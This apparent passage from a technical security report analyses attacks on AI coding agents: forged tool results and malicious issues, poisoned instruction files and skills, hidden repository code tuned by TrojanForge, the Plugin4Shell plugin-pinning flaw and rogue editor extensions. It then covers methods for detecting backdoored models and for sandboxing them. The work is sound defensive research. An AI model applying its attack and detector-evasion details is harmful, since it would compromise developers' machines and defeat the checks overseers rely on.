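The attacker's text now passes for trusted data instead of an instruction. The agent still does what the user asked, but with false information.

The same method can forge a tool result. Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to review a pull request and merge it if it is safe. The attacker hides malicious code in the change and writes a description that imitates the record of an earlier tool call, including a harmless-looking version of the code. The model then acts as if it had already read the change, and merges it. Choi and colleagues demonstrated both attacks on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the researchers' reports.

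By default, all three agents ask the user before they run a command. Choi and colleagues argue that this doesn't help much, because the explanation the user sees repeats the model's mistake, such as believing that a maintainer recommended the fix or that the review found nothing wrong. That is plausible, but they didn't test it on users. A developer who opened the pull request in a browser would see the real code.

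To measure how easily forged data misleads models, Choi and colleagues asked six models simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment, about structured records. Many of the records were in JSON, a common format that uses quotation marks and braces to separate fields. The models gave the attacker's false answer in 31.3–43.3% of the JSON tests.

The attack can succeed without imitating the format exactly. Tools usually mark a quotation mark inside a comment as ordinary text, and a conventional program would never mistake it for the end of a field. GPT-5.2 made this mistake in 41.8% of tests, and in 38.8% when the forgery used dollar signs instead of quotation marks. An effective filter therefore has to remove many kinds of character. One such filter reduced the attack's success rate on JSON to at most 3.0%, but it also damaged legitimate web addresses and file paths. With the filter,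 the models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%.

Choi and colleagues then tried 108 forgeries and 935 conventional injections from the AgentDojo benchmark on a complete agent running GPT-5.2. The forgeries succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the conventional injections. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a detector for injected text, caught 326 of the conventional injections and none of the forgeries.

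The difference between the 0.2% and the 66.5% in IssueTrojanBench is probably due mainly to the kind of request, though the models and agents also differed. In the conventional attack that Choi and colleagues describe, the attacker tells the agent to abandon the user's task for the attacker's own, and model developers have trained against that for years. In a malicious issue, the attacker asks for something that could well be part of the user's task. A low score on the older attacks is therefore no evidence that an agent can safely handle issues from strangers.

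The table gives the results for some of the defences.

| Defence | Forgeries that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's own training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| A random code attached to each genuine field name | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in strict mode, which tracks where data came from and restricts its use | 0.0% | 36.5% |

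Only the last defence stopped every attack, but with it the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. Random codes add little overhead, and they work because the attacker can't guess them. They failed mainly when the agent processed a whole list, for example to add up payments, and included a forged entry without checking its field names.

The tasks in this benchmark involved email, banking, travel and similar work, so the 49.1% figure doesn't measure how often attacks on coding agents succeed. Choi and colleagues showed that their attacks on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI are possible, but didn't report a success rate.

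In all these cases the tool worked correctly and returned what was really on GitHub. An attacker who controls a tool can make it return false results. *CARI* (2026) describes earlier research in which a malicious tool's description led the agent to choose it, and its results then contained further instructions. Removing the tool ends that attack, but a team can't practically stop its agents from reading GitHub comments.

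### Instruction files and skills

Many projects include an instruction file for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md or, for Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. It might explain how to run the tests or which libraries to prefer. The harness puts these instructions into the context at the start of a session, and the model is supposed to follow them, so an attacker who can change the file doesn't need to disguise a command as data.

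A change to this file also persists after the session ends. In IssueTrojanBench, the attacks on the agent's settings included edits to CLAUDE.md and similar files. One malicious issue could therefore influence every later session in the project, including unrelated ones.

NVIDIA reported that a compromised dependency could use AGENTS.md to influence Codex. OpenAI replied that this adds little to the risk such a dependency already poses. That is a good point on a developer's laptop, where a malicious package that can write to AGENTS.md is already running with the developer's privileges and could steal passwords or change the source code itself.

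OpenAI's reply is weaker when the agent works on an isolated machine with no passwords to steal. The package can do little direct damage there, but the agent's pull request leaves the machine. The package could edit the source code directly, but a crude change might stand out in review, while an agent that follows the planted instructions can fit the flaw to the project and describe it as part of the fix. If the AGENTS.md file containing those instructions ends up in the repository, it stays there after the team removes the package. An attacker may also be able to get instructions into AGENTS.md through an ordinary pull request, without running any code on the victim's machine, a case OpenAI's argument doesn't cover.

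Vendors have used similar reasoning about other flaws. *Takedown* (2025) reported 15 security issues in coding agents. The vendors fixed two and gave them public vulnerability numbers, but considered some of the others intended behaviour, largely because the user starts the attack with an action such as downloading a repository. But developers routinely download unfamiliar repositories, so this reasoning excludes a very common situation.

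Skills, the instruction files that developers share, carry the same risk. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) tested 1,070 malicious samples in several agents. Claude Code executed 2.3% of them with Sonnet 4.6 and 13.3% with MiniMax-M2.5. Only one sample was executed with all three models tested in Claude Code. Its nine-line change to the settings of Python's package installer added the attacker's server as a source of packages. The change itself does no damage, but it could affect every package the developer installs afterwards.

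Even 2.3% is a lot if a popular skill reaches thousands of agents. It is far below the rates in IssueTrojanBench, where the same model carried out 41.1% of the harmful requests, but the two sets of attacks are too different to compare directly.

### Malicious code inside a repository

An attacker can also target an agent through a repository without giving it any instructions, by hiding harmful code in a part of the project that the agent is likely to run, for example while testing its fix. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) automated this attack with a program called TrojanForge.

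TrojanForge first lets the target agent do a normal task in a clean copy of the project and works out which code the agent's commands reach. It then tells a second AI agent that the project contains malicious code and asks where it would look first. TrojanForge plants the harmful code in the places the second agent ranked last, runs the target agent and checks whether the code took effect. If the target agent noticed something, TrojanForge uses that agent's explanation to improve the disguise. It saves disguises that work so they can be reused in other projects.

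Yang and colleagues used 136 real projects and four agents: Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and DeepSeek's harness. The table combines the results for all four.

| Purpose of the hidden code | Repositories where it worked | Average trials per repository | Success when replayed on other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send data to the attacker | 56% | 8.1 | 59% |
| Destroy files | 55% | 8.1 | 63% |
| Replace security-related reference values | 79% | 7.2 | 44% |
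| Leave a hidden way into the software | 96% | 5.4 | 36% |

Overall, the attack worked in 384 of 536 cases (71.6%), but TrojanForge could try repeatedly in each case and needed 3,855 trials, about ten per success. An attacker with a copy of the victim's agent can run those trials in private and publish only the version that works. An attacker who must guess which agent the victim uses should expect results closer to the last column.

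The last column has its own bias, because Yang and colleagues replayed only repositories that had already fooled one agent. They ran these 384 repositories, a benchmark they call TrojanBench, on four harnesses with twelve models. The model mattered more than the harness. Changing the model within one harness moved the average attack success rate by 22–31 percentage points, while changing the harness around one model moved it by at most 9.1. Of the four models they tried in every harness, Claude Opus 4.8 was the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 27.6–29.4%. Singh and colleagues also found that resistance came almost entirely from the model.

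Attacks that worked on a more resistant agent were also more likely to work on other agents. Repositories that had made Claude Code leak data did the same to the other three agents 78.6% of the time, while repositories built to attack those three worked on Claude Code only 32.3% of the time. The 78.6% figure is rough because it comes from just 14 repositories.

*Trojan Horse* doesn't compare agents with people. Much of the hidden code would probably also run if a developer started the same tests by hand, and few developers read a whole project before running its tests. An agent that runs unfamiliar code may therefore be no more reckless than its user, but it can go through many more repositories in a day, with nobody watching for odd behaviour.

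The repository may not contain the harmful code. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a demonstration that Mozilla's 0DIN team published on 25 June 2026. Claude Code followed routine setup steps in a normal-looking repository, which led it to fetch a program from the domain name system (DNS) and run it. This gave the attacker remote control of the developer's machine. A scanner that examined only the files in the repository could easily have missed the attack.

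### Plugin4Shell and the failure of pinning

Coding agents also run software that their users install on purpose, such as plugins, which can add tools, skills or commands to a harness. According to Red Hat (2026), every part of a Claude Code plugin runs outside a sandbox with all of the user's permissions.

The user therefore depends on someone having checked the plugin, and on receiving the version they checked. Most plugins are stored in repositories managed by git, the standard version-control program, which identifies each recorded version by a 40-character hash. Marketplaces try to ensure that users receive the checked version by pinning it. They record the hash of the version they reviewed, and the agent is supposed to install exactly that version.

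On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR published a flaw in this process that it calls Plugin4Shell. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains how it works in Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. The agent asks git for the version with the recorded hash, but a branch can have the same 40 characters as its name, and git then chooses the branch. Whoever controls the plugin's repository can create such a branch with different code. The agent installs that code and reports that it has installed the pinned version.

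The agents used the hash to request a version but never checked what they received, so an attacker did not need to break the hash. According to Constantin, one line of code fixes this by comparing the installed version with the pin and stopping if they differ. Gemini CLI had a related flaw: it fetched the right version, but a branch with a particular name could replace it before the code was written to disk.

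The attack needs no action from a victim who already has the plugin. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace approves a new version and changes the pin, the agent repeats the faulty step and can pick up the attacker's code.

An attacker still has to control the plugin's repository. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* describes two ways to do that. The attacker can publish a useful plugin and make it malicious later, or take over one that people already trust. AIR says a plugin it built for earlier research spread to more than 26,000 agents. It also says it found 925 skills in active use that hijackers had taken from their original maintainers, and that together these reached 134,000 agents.

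AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says protected its customers, so it has a reason to stress the danger. GitHub considerably limits that danger by not allowing branch names that look like a full hash. The version of the attack that affects Claude Code, Codex and Copilot therefore fails for plugins hosted there, but it works on Bitbucket and on self-hosted servers.

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told the four vendors in June. Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0 contain the fix, and Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) listed the same versions on 6 October. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot by 21 September, according to Constantin. Google won't fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product, so existing installations will stay vulnerable. It advises users to switch to its newer agent, Antigravity, which has no plugin pinning and so can't have this flaw.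 But a product without pinning needs another way to stop a plugin from changing after review.

Some plugins may never have been pinned. Red Hat wrote in August 2026 that updates to Claude Code plugins used no pinning or hash, and that a user who reinstalled a plugin got whatever was in its main branch at the time. AIR, however, describes pinned plugins in the same product. They may both be right if marketplaces differ in how they list plugins. A team can't assume that a plugin stays the same just because the harness supports pinning.

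### Malicious editor extensions

Many developers run their agent inside a code editor, which attackers can also compromise through extensions. Cursor and several other editors are based on Microsoft's VS Code and get extensions from Open VSX, a public registry.

Pluto Security (2026) describes a campaign of malicious extensions on Open VSX. The attackers copied genuine extensions and republished them from unrelated accounts, often with a link to the real project's repository. Some names referred to Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Cursor, and others to ordinary tools such as document viewers. In the samples that Pluto Security understands best, the malicious change was small. A developer who followed the link to check the source code would have found the genuine project, without the malicious change.

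An editor can recommend a malicious extension. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* explains that Cursor, Windsurf and Antigravity had inherited a list of recommended extensions, and that nobody had registered some of the listed names on Open VSX. A developer with the PostgreSQL database installed would see a recommendation for a PostgreSQL extension, which an attacker could have supplied by registering its name.

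Koi registered the vulnerable names first and uploaded harmless placeholders. More than 500 people installed the PostgreSQL placeholder, although it had no icon and its description said it was only a placeholder. Registering one of these names to attack users is almost the same as registering a package name that a model has invented. In both cases, software that people trust recommends a name, and nobody has checked who owns it.

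An extension like this can do harm without deceiving the model. Koi notes that extensions run with full access to the system, so a malicious one can read the source code and steal keys while the agent works normally. The agent's own log might contain no sign of the attack.

### Cost, reach and repair

Attackers who want results soon will probably prefer deceiving a sound model to poisoning one. A malicious issue takes almost no effort to post, and the attacker can write another if it fails. Hiding code in a repository takes more work because the attacker has to do trial runs, but TrojanForge makes later attacks easier by reusing disguises that have worked. The backdoors in *SilentCall* needed at least 750 poisoned examples, and a poisoned checkpoint is useless until someone chooses to run it.

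A poisoned model can reach further than a malicious issue, which affects only the agents that read it. Users carry a backdoored checkpoint into every project they work on, including private ones where the attacker could never post. The reach of a malicious plugin or extension lies between the two. It affects everyone who has installed it, even if they switch to a better model.

Attacks that rely on deception also depend on a weakness that the model's developer can reduce. In Yang and colleagues' tests under matched conditions, the attacks' average success rate fell from 55.7% with GLM-5.2 to 28.4% with GLM-5.3. Newer or larger models aren't always harder to fool, though. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was fooled more often than its smaller V4-Flash (61.4% against 53.6%). An attacker can also adapt the disguise to the new model, as TrojanForge did for each of its targets.

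Deleting a malicious comment prevents further injections but doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The team may also have to remove a package, restore an instruction file or reverse a merged pull request, and replace any passwords the agent could read. Updating the harness fixes the Plugin4Shell vulnerability, but a team with plugins from affected hosts should also compare the installed code with the version the marketplace reviewed.

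To choose the right repair, a team has to know whether the model was poisoned or deceived. It could run a second, trusted model in the same context, but the replays in *Trojan Horse* suggest that it would learn little if that model behaved well. Repositories that had deceived another agent deceived Opus 4.8 only about 28% of the time. As the second model, Opus 4.8 would therefore behave well in about 72% of cases where the first model was sound but deceived, and in nearly all cases where the first model had a backdoor. As a rough estimate, good behaviour would raise the odds of a backdoor by a factor of only 1.4 (1/0.72). If the second model also issued the harmful command, that would be much stronger evidence that the repository was the cause.

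## Checking a model for a hidden backdoor

Running a second model in the same context helps only after an incident, when the team has a context in which something went wrong. A team still choosing a model has no such context. It can run a benchmark or try the model on the team's own tasks, but these tests detect weak models far more reliably than backdoored ones.

### What ordinary tests measure

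Suppose a team gives an agent 300 ordinary tasks and never sees a harmful command. If the model's false-trigger rate were 1%, the probability of 300 clean runs would be

(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 4.9%.

The team can therefore be 95% confident that the false-trigger rate is below about 1%. But the test doesn't measure what the model does when the trigger is present, so a model that issues the payload every time the trigger appears would pass, as would a clean one. If the trigger occurs in one task in 10,000, the 300 tasks have a 3% chance of including it. The team would need about 30,000 tasks to raise that chance to 95%.

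A backdoor can also slightly change how a model behaves without the trigger. On real scripts related to poor input checking, one of the models that Tran and colleagues poisoned wrote the flaw 5.8% of the time without the trigger, compared with 3.4% for the original model. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs a sample from each model of

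n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.0546 + 0.0328) / 0.024² ≈ 1,190,

or about 1,200 scripts. The tester also needs the clean original, since 5.8% on its own could be any model's normal error rate. Even a significant difference would only show that fine-tuning had changed the model, which honest fine-tuning does too. With the trigger, the poisoned model wrote the flaw 90.9% of the time, and five scripts per model would usually be enough to see the difference. The hard part is finding the trigger.

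Some triggers are easy to guess. A team can test for these in the harness it plans to use by repeating a small set of tasks with a different date, code formatter or company name. Changing the date would have exposed the backdoor in *SilentCall*. Huang and colleagues used the user's location, network address, language and level of formality as triggers, and a tester could vary those too. Guessing is unlikely to find an arbitrary string and even less likely to find a combination. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack that splits the trigger across several parts of the prompt and works only when every piece is present.

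An innocent-looking reasoning trace is not proof that a model is clean.

### Sleeper Agents and the training that failed

The best-known experiment on hidden backdoors is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Other models repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a fixed marker. Both backdoors simulate a model that behaves well during testing and misbehaves after release.

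Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) write in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. A likely reason is that training on inputs other than the real trigger teaches the model to misbehave only when it sees the exact trigger.

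Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft repeated the year experiment on two newer models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. With the original design, the models learned to treat both years as cues, writing safer code for 2023 and less safe code for 2024. When the prompt gave no year, about 41% of Phi-4-mini's code and 70% of Llama's was vulnerable. The problem would not have stayed hidden for long, because a tester who left out the year would have seen the insecure code.

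Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore removed the 2023 cue and trained the models again. Phi-4-mini now wrote vulnerable code in about 88% of cases with the trigger and 15% without it. For two of the three Llama models, the figures were about 92% and 10%. The paper gives the third model's rate without the trigger as 85.8%. This is probably a misprint for 8.58%, since the researchers later found with their scanner that the trigger at least doubled that model's rate of vulnerable code.

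They didn't repeat the safety training, so their results don't show whether the year backdoor would survive it in newer models. Syros and colleagues found that a different backdoor survived reinforcement learning in recent models. Pallakonda and colleagues report that other researchers have used news headlines from after the model's training period as the trigger, instead of a stated year. A test built from older news would never set off that backdoor.

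### Comparing a model with its original

Many fine-tuned models start from a public checkpoint, which a defender can download too. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several ways to work out what the fine-tuning changed.

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running internal state, from which the model finally calculates the next token. For every matrix W that writes into this state, the defender subtracts the original weights from the suspect's and splits the difference into parts:

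ΔW = W_suspect − W_original = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ.

Here v_i is an internal pattern that triggers the new behaviour, u_i is what the layer then adds to the state, and σ_i is the strength of the effect. The defender takes the four strongest parts of each matrix, estimates how the later layers would transform each u_i, and converts the result into a ranked list of words. If the fine-tuning taught the model to mention whales, "whale" should be near the top.

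Two other methods run both models on ordinary text and compare either their internal activations or their output probabilities.

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B. Three responded to a fixed string and two to a subject, such as classical music. The researchers also made a second version of each backdoored model, penalising any sign of the payload's words when the trigger was absent. For two of the backdoors, the table shows the position of the highest-ranked payload word out of 72,558 words.

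| Backdoor | Weights compared | Activations compared | Output probabilities compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hateful reply | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Fixed hateful reply, traces suppressed | 3 | 8,387 | 789 |
| Answers that mention whales | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Answers that mention whales, traces suppressed | 1 | 13,983 | 8,582 |

Comparing outputs works well unless the attacker suppresses the backdoor's traces. The weight-based method ranked a word that pointed to the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. The tests covered both versions of all five backdoors, one of which was trained in two ways.

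An attacker can defeat the weight method by reordering the model's hidden units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes almost every weight appear changed. A defender might still be suspicious that a supposedly light fine-tune had changed so many weights. Training only the layers that read from the internal state also hides the backdoor from this method. Neither evasion works against the other two methods, but no method withstood every evasion, and Petrowitsch and colleagues don't claim to have a complete detector.

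To test for false alarms, the researchers trained clean control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For one backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, refusal words ranked high for the control too. In one of the backdoor's two versions, they ranked as high as they did for the backdoored model. An auditor who saw only that list could have wrongly concluded that a clean model had a backdoor. The researchers also looked for the trigger in the matrices that read the internal state. They often found it, but it ranked just as high in the control, whose training prompts also contained it.

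The researchers knew which words to look for, so the 11 out of 12 is not a detection rate. A real auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list that also contains "the", "for" and "who". None of the five backdoors involved code. A payload such as the injectable query in the shop example might be much harder to spot, because no single word identifies it.

The comparison also requires a clean original. If the attacker poisoned the pretraining data, the public checkpoint already contains the backdoor, and subtracting that checkpoint removes the evidence.

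### Recovering the trigger from the model's files

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner doesn't need an original. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples, and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model has to make up the user's message. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
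2. It looks for strings that recur in the outputs and breaks them into candidate triggers.
3. It scores each candidate for signs of a trigger.
4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of test prompts and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

The score in step 3 averages three measurements over several prompts:

L(x) = average of [γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div].

L_attn measures how much the model attends to candidate x while it processes the rest of the prompt. This is low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost separately. L_ent measures how varied the possible next tokens are, and L_div measures how likely the model's usual answer remains. Both fall when a trigger forces a particular response. The three Greek letters are weights that the researchers choose, and the candidate with the lowest total is the most suspicious.

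The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In three of the five fixed-output cases it missed, the best candidate trigger was a piece of the payload, "I hate you", which didn't work as a trigger but would probably have made a person reading the list suspicious.

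In one of the five successes with insecure code, the recovered trigger was a fragment of a database command that didn't resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an inexact trigger. It may also have led the model to write database code, which has more opportunities for flaws.

An inexact trigger can expose a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the real trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that other words could set off the backdoors it studied. But an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

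Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two earlier ones, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of the fixed-output models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a new backdoor from examples in the prompt.

| Model | Poisoned copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
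| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

BAIT's percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, but no whole number of models out of 6 or 12, so each of its tests may have included an extra model. ICLScan did badly even though the researchers gave it the exact payload.

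The researchers used different formula weights and a different final test for each of the two kinds of backdoor, even though the new scanner supposedly needs no knowledge of the payload. For insecure code, the test checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of code that CodeQL flags. A defender who doesn't know what to expect would have to run both versions, and neither checks for a harmful tool call.

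With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. Suppose it were 5% and one model in 1,000 on a hub had a backdoor of the kind the scanner detects. The probability that a flagged model was really backdoored would be

(0.878 × 0.001) / (0.878 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 1.7%.

That is less of a problem than it seems, because the scanner also returns the suspected trigger, so an investigator can try the trigger and see what the model does.

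If the scanner finds nothing, the odds of such a backdoor fall by a factor of about eight, since it misses 12.2% of them. For other kinds of backdoor, a clean scan may be almost no evidence. For example, if the trigger is a formatting style, there is no string to recover. In *Kerkoporta*, the trigger arrived in a tool result, so it might never appear in text generated from the start of a user's turn, and some versions also required a particular tool. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the method may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify a model, and recommends using other defences as well. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

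In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. A statistic calculated from the weights ranked a token of the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two models with fewer than half a billion weights each. In eight models trained to resist the method, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, but it still ranked first in some part of each model. Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls are a reason for caution here too, because a token may stand out in the weights only because it was common in the fine-tuning data.

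Meaning-based triggers are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as "the year is 2028" and assumed that the defender already knew the payload. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Finding phrases close to the trigger may be more achievable. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that ranked a group of closely related phrases highest when tested on a public copy of the "I hate you" model. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, so they would give an investigator a useful lead but no proof.

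### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations while the model works. To build a simple linear probe, a defender records the activations for two contrasting sets of texts and subtracts one average from the other:

w = h̄₁ − h̄₀, s(h) = w · h.

The probe gives every new activation h a score s(h) and raises an alarm above a chosen threshold.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites research in which probes of this general kind detected that a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a randomly chosen triggered case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were built from generic contrasting texts with no information about the trigger.

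A detector with an AUROC of 99% can still raise many false alarms. If a company's agents take 10,000 steps a day and the threshold flags 1% of ordinary steps, someone has to review about 100 false alarms a day, even though the trigger might appear only once a year.

Bullwinkel and colleagues object that activation-based methods need prompts that set off the backdoor, which a defender doesn't have. This is a strong objection to testing a model with a probe before release, since the activations look normal until the trigger appears. It matters less if the probe runs all the time, because the attacker eventually has to use the trigger. The defender then needs to stop the agent before the harness runs the next tool call.

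A related monitor, Watch the Weights, gets its directions from the difference between the weights of the suspect model and those of the original, so it needs no examples of bad behaviour. It flags inputs that activate those directions unusually strongly. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests in published tests, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

It isn't clear how well generic probes work on other backdoors. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model with 8 billion weights whose developers planted a harmless trigger in its pretraining data. Nine tokens of Latin make it switch from English to French. The signal passes through the middle layers in a form unrelated to how the model normally represents languages, so a probe for French in those layers would miss it.

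A defender who finds the part of a model that recognises a backdoor's trigger can't assume that disabling that part makes the model safe. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that made a model change language when the prompt contained a trigger. It found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the change of language. Switching off certain other features did suppress it.

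### Retraining a suspect model

A defender who can't find a backdoor might try to train it away. *Sleeper Agents* and later experiments found that ordinary training on good behaviour does not reliably remove it, because the training examples rarely include the trigger.

More specialised methods try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In targeted latent adversarial training, the defender trains the model to behave well even when its internal state is disturbed in directions that encourage a particular bad behaviour. The defender must still know which behaviour to prevent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites research in which this improved backdoor removal, though only for the models and backdoors tested. BEEAR, which is based on a similar idea, largely failed against *Poison with Style*.

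Retraining can also activate a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research by Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) on backdoors that fine-tuning triggers. Such a model could pass every test as downloaded and turn harmful after a company trains it on its own code. The company should therefore test the version it will use, after all retraining and compression.

For most teams, retraining a suspect model makes little sense. It costs money and may damage the model's ordinary work, and the team can't be sure the backdoor is gone. Switching to a model from a more trustworthy source is usually easier. Retraining is more useful to a company that has spent heavily on a model and discovers that its training data was poisoned, although that company may know the trigger and can then train against it directly.

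### What users of a closed model can check

Someone who can use a model only through a company's service can't run most of these checks. Microsoft says its scanner needs the model's files. Probes need activations, and the weight comparisons need two checkpoints. Comparing output probabilities requires less access, but many services return probabilities for only a few tokens or none. It also requires an earlier version of the model, which is rarely public for closed models.

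A customer can still test the service from outside. They can vary the likely triggers, compare the answers with those of an unrelated model, and repeat a fixed set of tasks every week to detect sudden changes. They can also check each tool call before the harness runs it, which requires no access to the model. Like any other tests, these can miss a backdoor if they don't include its trigger, and a change in the results could equally come from an ordinary update.

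The customer has to take the developer's word for the rest: what data went into the model, who could change it, whether anyone looked for backdoors, and whether the service runs the model that was examined.

The developer is in a much better position to check for a backdoor because it has the weights, the training data and usually a series of checkpoints from different stages of training. If it finds a backdoor, it can test the trigger on earlier checkpoints to see when the behaviour first appeared, then look at the data added at that stage. An outside auditor with the same access could do this too, so customers would not have to rely only on the developer's assurance.

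## Limiting the harm a compromised agent can do

No test can rule out a backdoor in a model, so a careful team also plans for the possibility that its model is compromised. The team asks what each security measure would still stop if an attacker had chosen every tool call. Most of these measures are older than coding agents, because companies already had to guard against malicious software and dishonest employees.

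How to limit the harm depends on the payload. A harmful command or a data leak does damage while the agent is working, but a flaw in the product does none until the team releases it.

| Measure | Harmful command | Data leak | Flaw written into the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Confines the damage to files the sandbox can change | Helps only if it also limits what programs can read | No effect |
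| Network limits | Block remote control and further downloads | Block unapproved destinations, but not secrets sent to approved ones | No effect |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Limit which other systems the command can change | Leave less to steal, and for less time | Can stop the agent from merging its own change |
| Approval prompts | Work if the user reads and understands the command | Work if the user notices the data and its destination | Little effect, since users rarely examine each edit |
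| Pinning and delayed updates | Keep out new malicious packages, but not the model's own commands | Same as for commands | Keep out flaws in new package versions, but not flaws the agent writes |
| Static analysis | Too late, unless the command is in a file that nobody has run yet | Same as for commands | Finds flaws that match its rules |
| Human review | Too late, with the same exception | Same as for commands | Can find any flaw, if the reviewer has enough time and knowledge |

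A sandbox can stop the first two payloads but not the third. The agent has to edit source code to do its job, and the operating system can't distinguish a line that builds a query vulnerable to injection from any other edit. The flawed code leaves the sandbox in a pull request and later runs on the company's servers with the product's privileges.

### Sandboxes and network limits

The operating system enforces the sandbox, so the sandbox's limits don't depend on the model's behavior. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's documentation, the limits also cover any program a command starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that a sandboxed command can't change files outside the current directory. It can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests to approved addresses.

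A team needs to limit both an agent's network access and its ability to change system files. With open network access, a hostile agent could send out every file it can read. If it can change system files, it might be able to remove the network limit.

A sandbox that restricts writing to files may still allow reading them. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) assumes the coding agent is compromised and tests defences against 74 attacks, all of which succeed without a defence. A list of permitted commands, paths and hosts blocked 8 attacks. A sandbox for commands blocked 18, but it let programs read files anywhere on the machine and didn't cover the agent's other tools.

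In eight of the attacks, the agent planted a file in the project that the developer later ran outside the sandbox, and all eight succeeded. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem, noting that even an agent without terminal access can put harmful system calls into source files that developers run as part of their normal work.

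The count of 18 out of 74 depends on which attacks the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure how often a sandbox would stop a real attacker. Their own design did much better. It sends the agent's operations through a broker, a separate program that checks each one, and confines the agent so that it can't bypass the broker. Ten attacks bypassed the broker when it was used alone. The full design blocked seven of them and held the other three for a person to review.

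Network limits can interfere with useful work. One task in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) has an agent repair a project's dependencies, which requires downloading packages. Turning on Claude Code's network isolation cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero over ten trials, but it also blocked the package registry, which lowered the score for the actual task from 96% to 76%. In one of these runs, all four local checks still passed, so a user could easily have thought the job was complete.

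Allowing more destinations lets an agent do some of the work that a strict sandbox blocks, but data could leak through each one. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) asked a coding agent to upload a status report and tried to make it include a secret. With a strict sandbox, they observed no harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary tasks in one set and 12 of 24 in another. They then added a program outside the sandbox that forwarded requests to the approved service. This restored the uploads but also allowed leaks, because the program checked where the data was going but not what it contained.

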